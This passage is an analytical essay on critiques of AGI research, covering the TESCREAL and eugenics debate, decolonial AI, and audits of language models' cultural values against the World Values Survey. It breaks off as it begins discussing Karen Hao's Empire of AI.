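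3. Members of the bundle started the race to build AGI. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, wanted to create "transhuman AGI", and billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the movements and their causes.
4. The prejudices of the first wave persist. The authors' own page, DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism as widespread within the movement to build AGI.
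5. The attempt to build a machine for every purpose produces unsafe systems, because nobody can test a product that has no defined use. Marginalised people bear most of the harm, while warnings about extinction let the companies pose as guardians of humanity.
6. Researchers should therefore stop pursuing AGI and build systems for well-defined tasks.

A guide to the paper by Globaia associates these beliefs and people with the seven movements:

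| Movement | Central belief | People |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Humanity should use technology to transcend itself | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can expand without limit, helped by free markets | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon bring about a rupture in history | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism (modern form) | Our successors should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel |
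| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | The far future matters more than nearly anything happening today | Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill |

The argument depends heavily on what "eugenics" means in step 2. Torres describes transhumanism as "liberal eugenics", which leaves the choice to individuals instead of the state, though Torres expects that it would restrict freedom in practice. Galton would have recognised selecting an embryo for intelligence as eugenics, but not taking a drug to improve one's own memory, and building an AI system changes nobody's genes. Gebru and Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI shares with eugenics the aim of producing a superior kind of being.

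### Ranking peoples by intellect

The idea of intelligence provides the link to colonial rule. In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave traces the idea's history and argues that people have long used claims about intellect to justify dominating others. Aristotle held that some people had enough reason to follow instructions but not enough to direct their own lives, and were therefore slaves by nature. In 1550 the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used this doctrine to defend the conquest of the Americas in a debate at Valladolid.

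In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton sorted people into grades of ability without testing anyone. He placed the average African two grades below the average Englishman, and the average ancient Athenian two grades above. Four years later, he used his low estimate of Africans' ability as a reason to give their land to others. He wrote to The Times proposing that Chinese settlers move to East Africa, where he hoped they would displace the inhabitants.

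Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, take a similar history from the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter. In her account, Europeans gradually stopped dividing people by religion and began dividing them into humans and subhumans, according to whether they considered them rational. They classed Black and Indigenous people as subhuman, which served to justify enslaving them and to discredit their knowledge.

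Cave thinks this history still affects the debate about AI, because people who believe that the cleverest are entitled to rule have an obvious reason to fear a machine cleverer than themselves. That may explain why some successful professionals readily fear such a machine, but people can fear it for other reasons. For example, King Lobengula could fear the machine guns of the British South Africa Company, which invaded his territory in 1893, without thinking that the British deserved to rule.

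In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and Kanta Dihal examine humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock images and films, and argue that people in the English-speaking West mostly portray AI as white. They offer three explanations: white is the default in these countries, audiences there associate intelligence, professionalism and power with white people, and white machines make possible a fantasy of leisure in which robots have replaced servants and people of colour have vanished. The last explanation is hard to test, since a designer who copied earlier robots would produce the same images. The pictures are good evidence of how one culture imagines intelligence, but not of whether engineers can build it.

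### Do seven movements make one creed?

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's essay in the magazine Asterisk, is the most detailed reply to Torres. Brennan grants that the label has a use. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects AGI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to other stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, because a medieval peasant would first notice how much the two parties agree on, such as voting and the right to criticise rulers.

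But Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs as accepting all of them. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Brennan also denies that members of these movements act on their strangest thought experiments. Their philosophers discuss whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could justify letting people die now, but they generally treat this as a paradox to solve. Large funders divide their money between present and future people, and some people who work on preventing pandemics give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets.

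Torres had already answered part of this in the Truthdig conversation, saying that "accelerationists" and "doomers" want much the same future of digital minds and space colonies, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody first. The paper also accepts that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views, and claims only that the views drive the race. This is a fair defence of the bundle as a description of a shared vision, but the bundle still explains poorly what people do about AGI, since the same vision leads Andreessen to speed it up and Yudkowsky to try to stop it.

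Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, people who don't will worry more about climate change, and "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it." This is true only if the risk is large. A 10% risk of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, which would be a priority on almost any moral view. Toby Ord's estimate of the risk of extinction from climate change, one in a thousand, amounts to 8 million expected deaths, and a risk of one in a billion amounts to eight. But if future people count too, and there could be 10⁵⁸ of them, as Bostrom estimates, even the smallest of these risks outweighs every present need. Longtermism therefore affects the priorities of someone who thinks the risk is tiny much more than those of someone who thinks it is large.

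Brennan mostly responds to Torres's magazine articles, one of which called for slowing or halting technological innovation, and concludes that the critique comes from a rejection of progress. That conclusion doesn't fit the 2024 paper, which argues for AI with defined uses. Brennan also doesn't address the eugenic ancestry, which is the paper's main historical claim.

### Which links hold

The link between eugenics and transhumanism is well documented. Julian Huxley, an English biologist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, when he wrote that the human species could transcend itself if it wished. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. An account from the University of Fribourg quotes him telling a symposium in 1962 that civilisation was becoming "dysgenic", meaning that the less able were having too many of the children.

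The next link, from Huxley to the Extropians, is weaker. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988, 13 years after Huxley died. They used his word "transhumanism" and shared his hope of transcending human limits. But they were libertarians who wanted free individuals and markets to steer the future, whereas earlier eugenicists had relied on the state. A historian would need letters or reading lists to show that they took their ideas from Huxley and not, for example, from science fiction.

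The evidence linking the Extropians to today's companies is good again. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Shane Legg, co-author of the formula for universal intelligence, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, who used it as the title of a 2007 book. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, and Peter Thiel, a funder of Yudkowsky's institute, was among its first investors. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

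Other links depend on association. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. Gebru tweeted that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, according to People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023). The citation shows only that Bengio found something in Bostrom worth citing. Gebru also mentions California's central place in twentieth-century eugenics. The state sterilised more than 20,000 people, but sharing a state with eugenicists is hardly a link.

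A method may descend directly from eugenics without retaining anything harmful. Galton developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression while studying heredity, and epidemiologists now use them to show that pollution damages health in poor neighbourhoods. These methods descend from eugenics more directly than AGI does, yet nobody distrusts the results for that reason. Gebru and Torres need to show that eugenic ideas passed into AGI research along with the people and the terms. Goertzel's hope for transhuman AGI is some evidence that they did, but Legg's formula contains none of those ideas.

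### Older ideas of thinking machines

Researchers already wanted to build human-level intelligence before Huxley's essay appeared. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in a written conversation. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a workshop on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and it was held at Dartmouth College the following summer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) called human-level intelligence the field's "clear inspiration" and thinks this goal attracted most of its researchers for the first 60 years. The term AGI came later. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the term appealed to researchers who were frustrated with single-purpose programs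 such as Deep Blue and wanted to return to the original goal.

Objections to the goal are also old. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, traces six common criticisms of Turing's test largely to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. One is that imitating humans is harmful to society and should not be a goal for AI. A person can accept that objection without any view on where transhumanism came from.

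The fear of intelligent machines is older than the word "eugenics", which Galton coined in 1883. The Wire's *Thinking Intelligently About Machine Intelligence* discusses an 1863 essay in which the English writer Samuel Butler treated machines as a form of life. Butler expected them to become our masters, though he thought both sides benefited for the time being. In 1951 Turing cited Butler when he said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. This line of thought does not obviously derive from eugenics, but it could still interest a postcolonial critic, because Butler published the essay in New Zealand while he was a settler farming sheep on what had recently been Māori land.

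Gebru and Torres could reply that an old ambition doesn't explain the present race. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru recalls that a decade earlier, people who talked about saving the world from AI were on the fringe, and many in the field laughed at them. By 2023 they were at the forefront of the funding. Altman's remark about Yudkowsky supports this account, in which the TESCREAL bundle is one cause of AGI's return but not the source of the idea.

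Other scholars explain the race without eugenics. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of AI executives' views, attributes to them the belief that technology is the best way to solve problems. It also notes that longtermism can either present AGI as necessary for humanity's future or give people grounds to oppose it. Barkett emphasises corporate authority. Altman's 2024 essay starts the story of AI with people learning to melt sand into computer chips, which makes decisions by particular firms and investors look like the natural course of history. Commercial rivalry may be enough to keep the race going. In 2024, Meta announced that it would build general intelligence, even as its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was publicly ridiculing predictions of extinction.

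### Do the prejudices persist?

The best-known evidence for step 4 is an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, which Torres published in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. Bostrom wrote that Black people were more stupid than white people, and said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He has since apologised. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* adds that his published work had listed "dysgenic pressures" among the threats to humanity's existence.

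Effective altruists did not unite to defend Bostrom. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* condemned his words unequivocally. A post on the movement's forum, *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, criticised the apology itself, partly because Bostrom had left it to others to say whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. But the Centre's own record is mixed. It had tested a scoring system on people, according to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist cited by Gebru and Torres. Under that system, a candidate with an IQ of 100 lost points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn any.

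These examples show that some influential people held such views and that at least one institution tried ranking people by IQ, but not that the views are widespread among people who build AGI. To establish that, someone would have to survey AI developers and a comparison group, such as other software engineers.

Silva and Oduro came closest to a count by using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They stated in advance which results would contradict their expectations. Research on AI safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none made race central. Silva and Oduro cite Gebru and Torres and conclude that this omission follows from the field's intellectual roots.

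Their method partly guarantees this result. Each paper could belong to only one main class. The definition of "ethics" included discrimination, while that of "safety" covered dangers such as misuse and loss of control, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would normally count as ethics whatever its authors believed. They also found that, of 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. This finding is less vulnerable to the problem and shows a real division between the two fields. Specialisation could have caused that division as easily as inherited prejudice, and counting papers can't show which did.

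The charge of eugenics can also be about what AI systems do, which would matter even if their builders' ideas had no link to Galton. Quinn (2026) reviews the book *Disabling Intelligences*, which argues that AI systems act as engines of discrimination. An auditor could test this claim by checking, for example, whether a hiring program rejects disabled applicants who are as well qualified as those it accepts.

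### What the ancestry can support

This history does not show that AGI is undesirable or that its builders have bad motives, though some people draw those conclusions. Huxley's opinions are not evidence of what an engineer at OpenAI wants. Statements by living people are better evidence, but only about the speakers themselves, and AGI would not be undesirable just because some of its builders had bad motives.

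The argument from origins is strongest against value judgements, such as the belief that humans ought to give way to more intelligent successors. No experiment could confirm this belief, so its supporters tend to rely on its seeming obvious. If it seems obvious to them only because their culture has long ranked people's worth by intellect, then by the debunking test it is unjustified until they find another reason for it. Many supporters of AGI don't need this belief. A doctor who hopes that AI will speed up malaria research, for example, can think that all people count equally. The argument from origins is therefore stronger against replacing humanity than against building a useful machine.

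The argument from eugenics does not support the conclusion that AGI is impossible or its risks unreal, since those questions depend on how minds and machines work. At most, it could discredit forecasters who expected paradise or doom before they came to AI and would have kept expecting it whatever the machines did. But Bengio had worked on neural networks for decades before he began to warn about rogue AI. If accepting the risk is enough to place an expert in the TESCREAL bundle, no expert's judgment could count as independent support for it. Critics who reasoned this way would be dismissing disagreement much as Balfour dismissed Egyptian objections to British rule.

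Gebru and Torres also think that AGI would be unsafe, so they don't need to deny its risks. They write in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced, that undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Engineers can test a malaria-detection program on blood slides that experts have already examined, but no set of test cases covers a system sold for every purpose. This argument doesn't depend on any link between AGI and eugenics. It is limited, though, because developers can test a general system for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

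AlphaFold is a good example of what the paper recommends. It predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists can check its predictions against laboratory measurements. But DeepMind, which built it, was founded to build AGI, so investors in AGI helped pay for this specialized tool.

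## Decolonial AI: a 2020 DeepMind paper and the values of language models

In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed (DeepMind), Marie-Therese Png (University of Oxford) and William Isaac (DeepMind) applied decolonial theory to their own field. They wanted AI researchers to study colonial history because it could help them foresee whom a new system would harm. They did not ask DeepMind to give up its goal of building AGI, and they described their opinions as personal.

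Mohamed and colleagues called the problem "algorithmic coloniality". They extended Couldry and Mejias's idea of data colonialism to how algorithms then use the data to allocate resources, sort people and influence their behaviour. They divided the harms into oppression, exploitation and dispossession.

Algorithmic oppression occurs when an automated system reinforces a group's low position. Some American hospitals, for example, chose patients for extra care using a program that estimated how ill people were from how much their care had cost. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rejected more of the Black patients who needed help. This could happen without anyone intending it, because health systems wanted to cut costs and used the cost data they had.

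Algorithmic exploitation means taking advantage of people with weak legal protection. It includes low-paid work labelling training data and "beta-testing", which means trying out unfinished software on the public. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because both countries had weaker data protection laws than Britain. Mohamed and colleagues say the company intended to use the tools later in American and British elections. The dates fit Nigeria better than Kenya, which voted nine months after the 2016 American election.

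Algorithmic dispossession concerns rules that concentrate power or assets in a few hands. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows between countries at the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka because they did not see their priorities in it. Their power to refuse the declaration was weaker than the power to draft it.

It is harder to show that colonial history explains these cases. Mohamed and colleagues insist that any account of AI and power is incomplete without it. Yet Kenya passed its first general data protection law in 2019, and so did Thailand, which no European power colonised. Before then, Cambridge Analytica would have found the same legal gap in either country. Colonial rule may still have weakened Kenya's institutions, but the example alone doesn't show whether the gap came from that, from poverty or from the newness of the subject.

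### Three tactics and what came of them

Mohamed and colleagues proposed three tactics in response. One is a "critical technical practice", an idea from the AI researcher Philip Agre, who in 1997 urged engineers to examine the assumptions in their work as they did it. With this approach, an engineer checking whether a system does what its designer wanted would also ask whose wishes the designer had considered.

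Another is "reverse tutelage", in which the centre learns from the periphery. Their example is a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Users affected by the program exposed its faults, and its developers documented improvements in later versions. Finally, they want technologists to replace benevolence with solidarity by supporting groups through which people can shape or reject the systems that affect them. They mention Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly gathering of African machine learning researchers.

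They also admit that their theory has limits. Dividing the world into centres and peripheries can reduce it to "West and the rest". Such a division puts a Lagos banker at the periphery and an unemployed steelworker in Ohio at the centre. They warn against "speaking for the oppressed", a real danger for them since they write from London and Oxford. As a corrective, they recommend drawing on economics, history and literature, including Said's method of reading the accounts of coloniser and colonised side by side.

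The paper has influenced later research. In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2023) calls it "seminal" and dates the recent growth of research on decolonial AI from it. Zhang and Lu reuse its three forms of harm in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*.

The influence of "Decolonial AI" on practice is harder to establish. The documentation tools it recommends date from 2018 and 2019, and the Indaba, which Mohamed helped found in 2017, also predates it. In 2024 he and Isaac helped write a DeepMind study that asked members of underrepresented groups in the United States how a chatbot should respond, which comes close to reverse tutelage. But nothing public shows that DeepMind has trained a model differently because of the 2020 paper.

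Mohamed and colleagues raise the paper's central question, whose values AI systems would represent, in their criticism of the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines from a January 2017 conference in California. They object that the principles focused on autonomous weapons and the safety of AGI without addressing that question or recognising that conflict zones in developing countries would feel the danger first. The criticism is partly unfair, because only one of the principles is about autonomous weapons and another calls for AI to be compatible with cultural diversity. But the last principle states that superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals" without specifying who should judge which ideals those are.

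### Putting a survey to a language model

Researchers can partly measure whose values today's language models represent. They usually use the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have asked people in dozens of countries about religion, work, family and government since 1981. The researchers ask a model the same questions and compare its answers with those from each country.

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) took ten of the survey's questions, such as how proud people are of their nationality and which qualities children should learn at home. They asked each model ten times how a country's people would divide among the possible answers to each question, and averaged the results. They then turned the ten averages into a point on a standard map of the survey's results.

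One axis of the map runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival", a concern with economic and physical security, to "self-expression", which covers tolerance, equality and participation. The model's error for a country is the distance between the model's point and the survey's point.

In one of the first audits, in 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic asked a language model more than 2,500 questions from this survey and from Pew surveys. Its answers most resembled those of people in the United States and in some European and South American countries.

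In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the map. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), all five fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and far from much of the Global South. When Tao's team told the models to answer like an average person from a particular country, the newer models' answers moved closer to the survey for 71% to 81% of countries.

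*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a different error. It compared models' answers for different countries with survey results on six dimensions of culture. The models' answers clustered near the middle of almost every scale, understating the differences between countries.

Daryani and colleagues tested four newer models on 40 countries. The countries lie an average of 0.40 units from the centre of their map, so a model that gave the world average for every country would have an average error of about that much.

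| Model | Error, no country named | Error, country named | Average lag in years | Share of real change captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 4.5 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 6.0 | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 4.7 | 68% |

When the question mentioned only "a population of adults", every model was off by more than 0.40. Their default answers are therefore further from the typical country than a simple world average would be. Naming the country cut the error by well over half.

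The remaining errors don't divide neatly between Western and non-Western countries. The models were most accurate on Iran, with an average error of 0.09, and least accurate on Thailand, with 0.40. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors, although all three are rich and publish a great deal online. A model's home country is also a poor guide to the direction of its errors. Three of the four models placed countries too far toward self-expression, and Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, did so the most. Google's Gemini showed no such tilt.

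The last two columns of the table concern time. Daryani and colleagues compared each model's picture of a country with past surveys to find the closest match. On average, the closest survey was between four and a half and seven years older than the latest one. Ten countries had moved steadily in one direction since about 2000, and the models reproduced only about half to two thirds of that movement.

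Six other countries had reversed course. The four models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases. For Zimbabwe, Claude's answers reversed at the right survey, in 2012, but moved only 19% as far as Zimbabweans' own answers had. Daryani and colleagues worry that treating a society as fixed encourages people to see its values as part of its nature. Colonial officials often described their subjects this way, as Balfour did when he spoke of Egypt's long history of absolute government.

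The survey used for comparison also has faults. Its questions about politics and morals are most often missing in authoritarian, religious and war-torn countries, and nine of the 40 countries lacked at least one component of the map. People may also be guarded with interviewers. And a questionnaire can't measure values its designers didn't think to ask about, just as the intelligence tests that left out medicinal herbs couldn't measure knowledge of them.

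### Describing a country and advising its people

A model might describe Jordanian opinion accurately and still give a Jordanian user advice that assumes Californian values. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages, covering 13 language-country combinations. They framed each question in four ways: in the local language with no country mentioned, with a statement that the user came from the country, with an instruction to answer like someone from there, and as a request to predict how someone from there would answer.

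They scored the gap between each answer and the survey results on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a question has four answers, from "very important" to "not at all important", and a country's people divide equally between the first two. If a model chooses the fourth, it is three steps from half of the people and two steps from the rest. The average distance is 2.5 steps out of a possible 3, which gives a gap of 0.83. If naming the country moves the model to the second answer, the gap falls to 0.17, a gain of 0.67. The gap can't fall to zero because the model gives one answer and the people are divided, so some of the gap in any such audit is ordinary disagreement within a country.

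The table shows the average gain over each model's answer to the plain question in English. A negative number means the answers moved away from the survey.

| Framing | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User comes from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
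| Predict someone's answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Three of the four models did best when they had to predict. Telling a model where its user came from helped much less. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether it should have helped. A Jordanian who asks about a family quarrel may want an answer that fits Jordanian customs, but a Jordanian atheist may resent being treated as devout.

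Changing the language hardly helped. It shifted the answers by 0.10 to 0.14 on average, but mostly not toward those of the people who speak that language. This conflicts with an earlier audit, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), in which Liu, Kaneko and Chu used 259 of the survey's questions and concluded that the language of a prompt can steer a model significantly toward a country's opinions. The two teams used different models and questions, so it isn't clear which result is more general.

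The gains also varied by subject, with GPT-5.4 improving most on religion and science. All the models were less accurate at predicting trust in institutions, and GPT-5.4 did not predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. That may be the model's error, or respondents may be overstating their trust, since people in a one-party state have reasons to tell a stranger that they trust the government.

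### Do the answers depend on the question?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such audits measure a property of the model at all. They tested three assumptions behind them:

- A model's closeness to a culture stays the same however the auditor asks.
- Agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others.
- A prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture.

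All three fared badly. The models' answers varied widely with the question's format, results on some cultural dimensions did not carry over to others, and prompts steered the models erratically. Small changes in method could therefore lead an auditor who ran only a few tests to nearly opposite conclusions about the same model.

Daryani and colleagues partly answer this objection. They asked for percentages instead of a single answer, and they cite work by Liu and others in which rewording such prompts barely changed the percentages, with correlations above 0.96. This addresses the effect of wording but not of format, since asking for percentages is itself a choice of format.

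Wedgwood and colleagues' results support Khan and colleagues on two points. GPT-5.4's gain more than doubled when the auditors asked it to predict a person's answer instead of answering as that person. On trust in institutions, Qwen moved slightly away from the survey, although it gained as much as GPT-5.4 on religion and science.

The objection rules out sentences such as "GPT has Protestant European values", which treat a model as a person with settled convictions, but it still allows narrower findings. Several teams, using different methods, have found that when a prompt names no country, models' answers differ greatly from those of people in most countries, and that naming a country usually brings the answers closer to those of its people. To learn what values a model applies when it gives advice, an auditor would do better to collect the advice itself, for example by asking about the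 same family quarrel in Amman and in Oslo.

### Retraining the model or building a separate tool

Mohamed and colleagues distinguish several meanings of decolonising knowledge. It can mean replacing Western knowledge with local knowledge, as the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o argued when he called for African languages to replace English in teaching and debate. It can also mean keeping existing knowledge and adding other kinds. Two proposals for language technology roughly correspond to these meanings.

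Varshney, who works at IBM, focuses on alignment, the stage of training that makes a language model behave as its developer wants. He argues that companies do this in a colonial way, treating one morality as correct for everyone. They sell access to closed models that customers can't retrain to follow different values. They start from Western philosophy and documents such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Anthropic used among the principles for its Claude models. And they teach values through explicit instructions, while many traditions teach them through stories, music and dance.

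His alternative comes from Hindu thought, which distinguishes duties common to everyone, such as telling the truth and not harming living things, from viśeṣa-dharma, the duties of a particular person in a particular situation. A soldier who believes in non-violence may kill an enemy in battle, and a doctor who believes in honesty may lie to spare a patient from shock. Western professional ethics contains similar exceptions, such as the defence lawyer who keeps a client's guilty secret, so the contrast is less sharp than Varshney makes it. But the idea leads him to a definite design:

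1. A developer releases a language model that anyone can download and modify.
2. Each community collects its principles, stories and other sources of moral knowledge, and engineers turn them into a small add-on for the model.
3. An open library stores the add-ons, and anyone may revise them.
4. A controlling program examines each conversation and decides which add-ons to apply.

The add-ons use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA can adjust it with two tables of 4,096 by 8, which together hold about 65,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

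Varshney uses a story from the Mahābhārata to explain why cost matters. The royal archery teacher Droṇa refuses to teach Ekalavya, a boy from a tribal people. Ekalavya makes a statue of Droṇa, practises in front of it and becomes the best archer in the world. Droṇa then demands his right thumb as a fee. On this view, free access to a model is worth little if using it costs a community more than it can afford.

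Part of the plan already works. Jacaranda Health, which runs a maternal health service in East Africa, further trained Meta's Llama 2 on 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Swahili to answer questions about health and farming. But local models don't always match local opinion better. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three small models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi speakers, and none predicted local opinion as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini. When asked to predict survey answers, the Arabic model, Jais, moved further from the actual results, while all four general models moved closer. The general models are much bigger, so the comparison does not show what a large local model could do.

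The controlling program is the least developed part of the design. Suppose a young woman in Lucknow asks whether she should marry a man of another caste. The library may hold one add-on from her parents' temple and another from a women's organisation. Varshney suggests a program that learns from feedback which add-on suits which context, but whoever decides what counts as good feedback then decides which add-on is used to answer her. He also acknowledges that nobody has benchmarks for harms specific to one context.

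Te Hiku Media, a nonprofit Māori radio station in New Zealand, has broadcast for decades in te reo Māori, a language that colonial policy nearly destroyed. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Karen Hao says the station wanted to open its archive so that learners could hear elders whose speech predated colonial influence on the language. Few people had both the skill and the time to transcribe the recordings, so the station built a speech recognition tool.

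Throughout the project, Te Hiku's staff asked the community whether it wanted the tool and what the tool should do. They also promised never to give the data to large technology companies. The station's leaders, Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones, call data "the last frontier of colonization". In 2018 the station invited the public to read Māori phrases aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days. The response suggests that people will readily give data to an organisation they trust to look after it.

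Te Hiku controls its own archive, but not everything Māori speakers have put online. In 2023 its staff complained that OpenAI had trained its speech model Whisper on more than a thousand hours of Māori audio. Te Hiku's transcription tool also does a much narrower job than a chatbot. A transcription is right or wrong whatever the listener thinks about marriage, so the station could serve its community without settling what the community believes. Hao wants more small systems like this, but people in New Zealand, including Māori, also use general chatbots, and somebody has to decide how those chatbots answer.

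### Who speaks for a culture?

Someone has to write Varshney's add-ons, and he knows that choosing Hinduism makes the question of who should do it especially hard. Critics he cites consider the tolerant Hinduism that liberals remember a disservice to Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy, and to India's tribal peoples. He grants that his account can look idyllic, and that his own Hinduism dates from about 1970, when his parents left India. He replies, quoting another writer, that Hindus can separate their tradition from caste and that discarding the whole tradition would be a mistake.

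That may be right, but Hindus disagree about it, and a library of add-ons doesn't settle their disagreement. In 1927 B. R. Ambedkar, the best-known Dalit leader, publicly burned the Manusmṛti, an ancient legal treatise that sets out duties by caste. If he and his opponents had each written an add-on, both would have been Hindu in origin.

Zhang and Lu make this point more generally, arguing that categories such as "Global South users" turn divided societies into fixed units, and that a well-paid urban technologist and a content moderator in the same country may have little in common. Audits that compare a model with a national average have the same weakness. Zhang and Lu would give more say to the people most exposed to harm from AI. This rule is sensible when the harm is obvious, as it is for a moderator who watches violent videos all day, but in other cases people would have to argue about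 who is most exposed.

Te Hiku has an easier task, since it needs authority only over recordings, but it still faces the question. Many of the elders in its archive are dead and can't consent to new uses of their voices. Māori also belong to many tribes with different dialects, and a station in the far north does not represent all of them.

### When local values conflict with rights

In several countries in the World Values Survey, most people say that homosexuality is never justifiable. A model that matched their answers would score well in an audit against the survey, but its reply to a gay teenager might be that he should be ashamed. Wedgwood and colleagues therefore warn that matching a survey does not make a model's answers morally correct.

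For such cases, Varshney can appeal only to the common duty not to harm. But his examples of the soldier and the doctor show that circumstances can override common duties, and he doesn't say who may decide when they do. He is also suspicious of limits set from outside. When others object that models with few controls are dangerous, he replies that dismantling such "paternalistic arguments" is what decoloniality means. This leaves the gay teenager with only the protection his own community chooses to give him.

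Varshney treats human rights as another form of moral universalism that can be criticized as colonial. History partly supports him. When the UN adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, only four African countries were members, and Britain and France still ruled most of the continent. But the Indian delegate Hansa Mehta persuaded the drafters to change "all men" to "all human beings", and South Africa, which was then introducing apartheid, abstained from the vote. The following year India adopted a constitution that abolished untouchability, drafted by a committee that Ambedkar chaired. People under colonial and racial rule had good reasons to want rights that no local majority could remove.

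Varshney reports that supporters of Hindutva, or Hindu nationalism, have also borrowed the arguments of decolonial theory to justify vigilante violence and laws against Muslims. He calls this a perversion of the theory and describes his own proposal as the opposite of that. But his requirements are that a model be open and that its values come from the community, and a Hindu nationalist group could meet both.

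This kind of borrowing is older than AI. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, cites the historian Adom Getachew's argument that Western powers took over the word "decolonization". They presented independence as the natural result of empire while keeping the new states economically dependent.

The risk is greatest where people can't opt out. A Māori speaker who dislikes how Te Hiku runs its archive can decline to record for it. If an Indian state government gave its welfare chatbot an add-on written by Hindu nationalists, a Muslim widow who needed her pension would still have to use the chatbot.

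## Empire of AI: wages in Kenya and water in Chile

Critics also object to the wages AI companies pay and the water they use. Both are central to the journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a bestselling book about OpenAI which argues that the leading AI companies have become empires. Claims about dollars or litres are easier to check than claims about worldviews, and one reader found that the book's comparison of water use by a planned data centre in Chile and the surrounding town was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

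### The parallels with empire

Hao summarised her case in October 2025, in an interview with the climate news outlet Drilled. She compares AI companies with empires in four ways:

- They take resources. Empires took land, metals and crops, and AI companies need data, energy, minerals, land and water.
- They exploit labour. A chatbot depends on many people who label data and screen out violent material, and companies hire them where wages are low.
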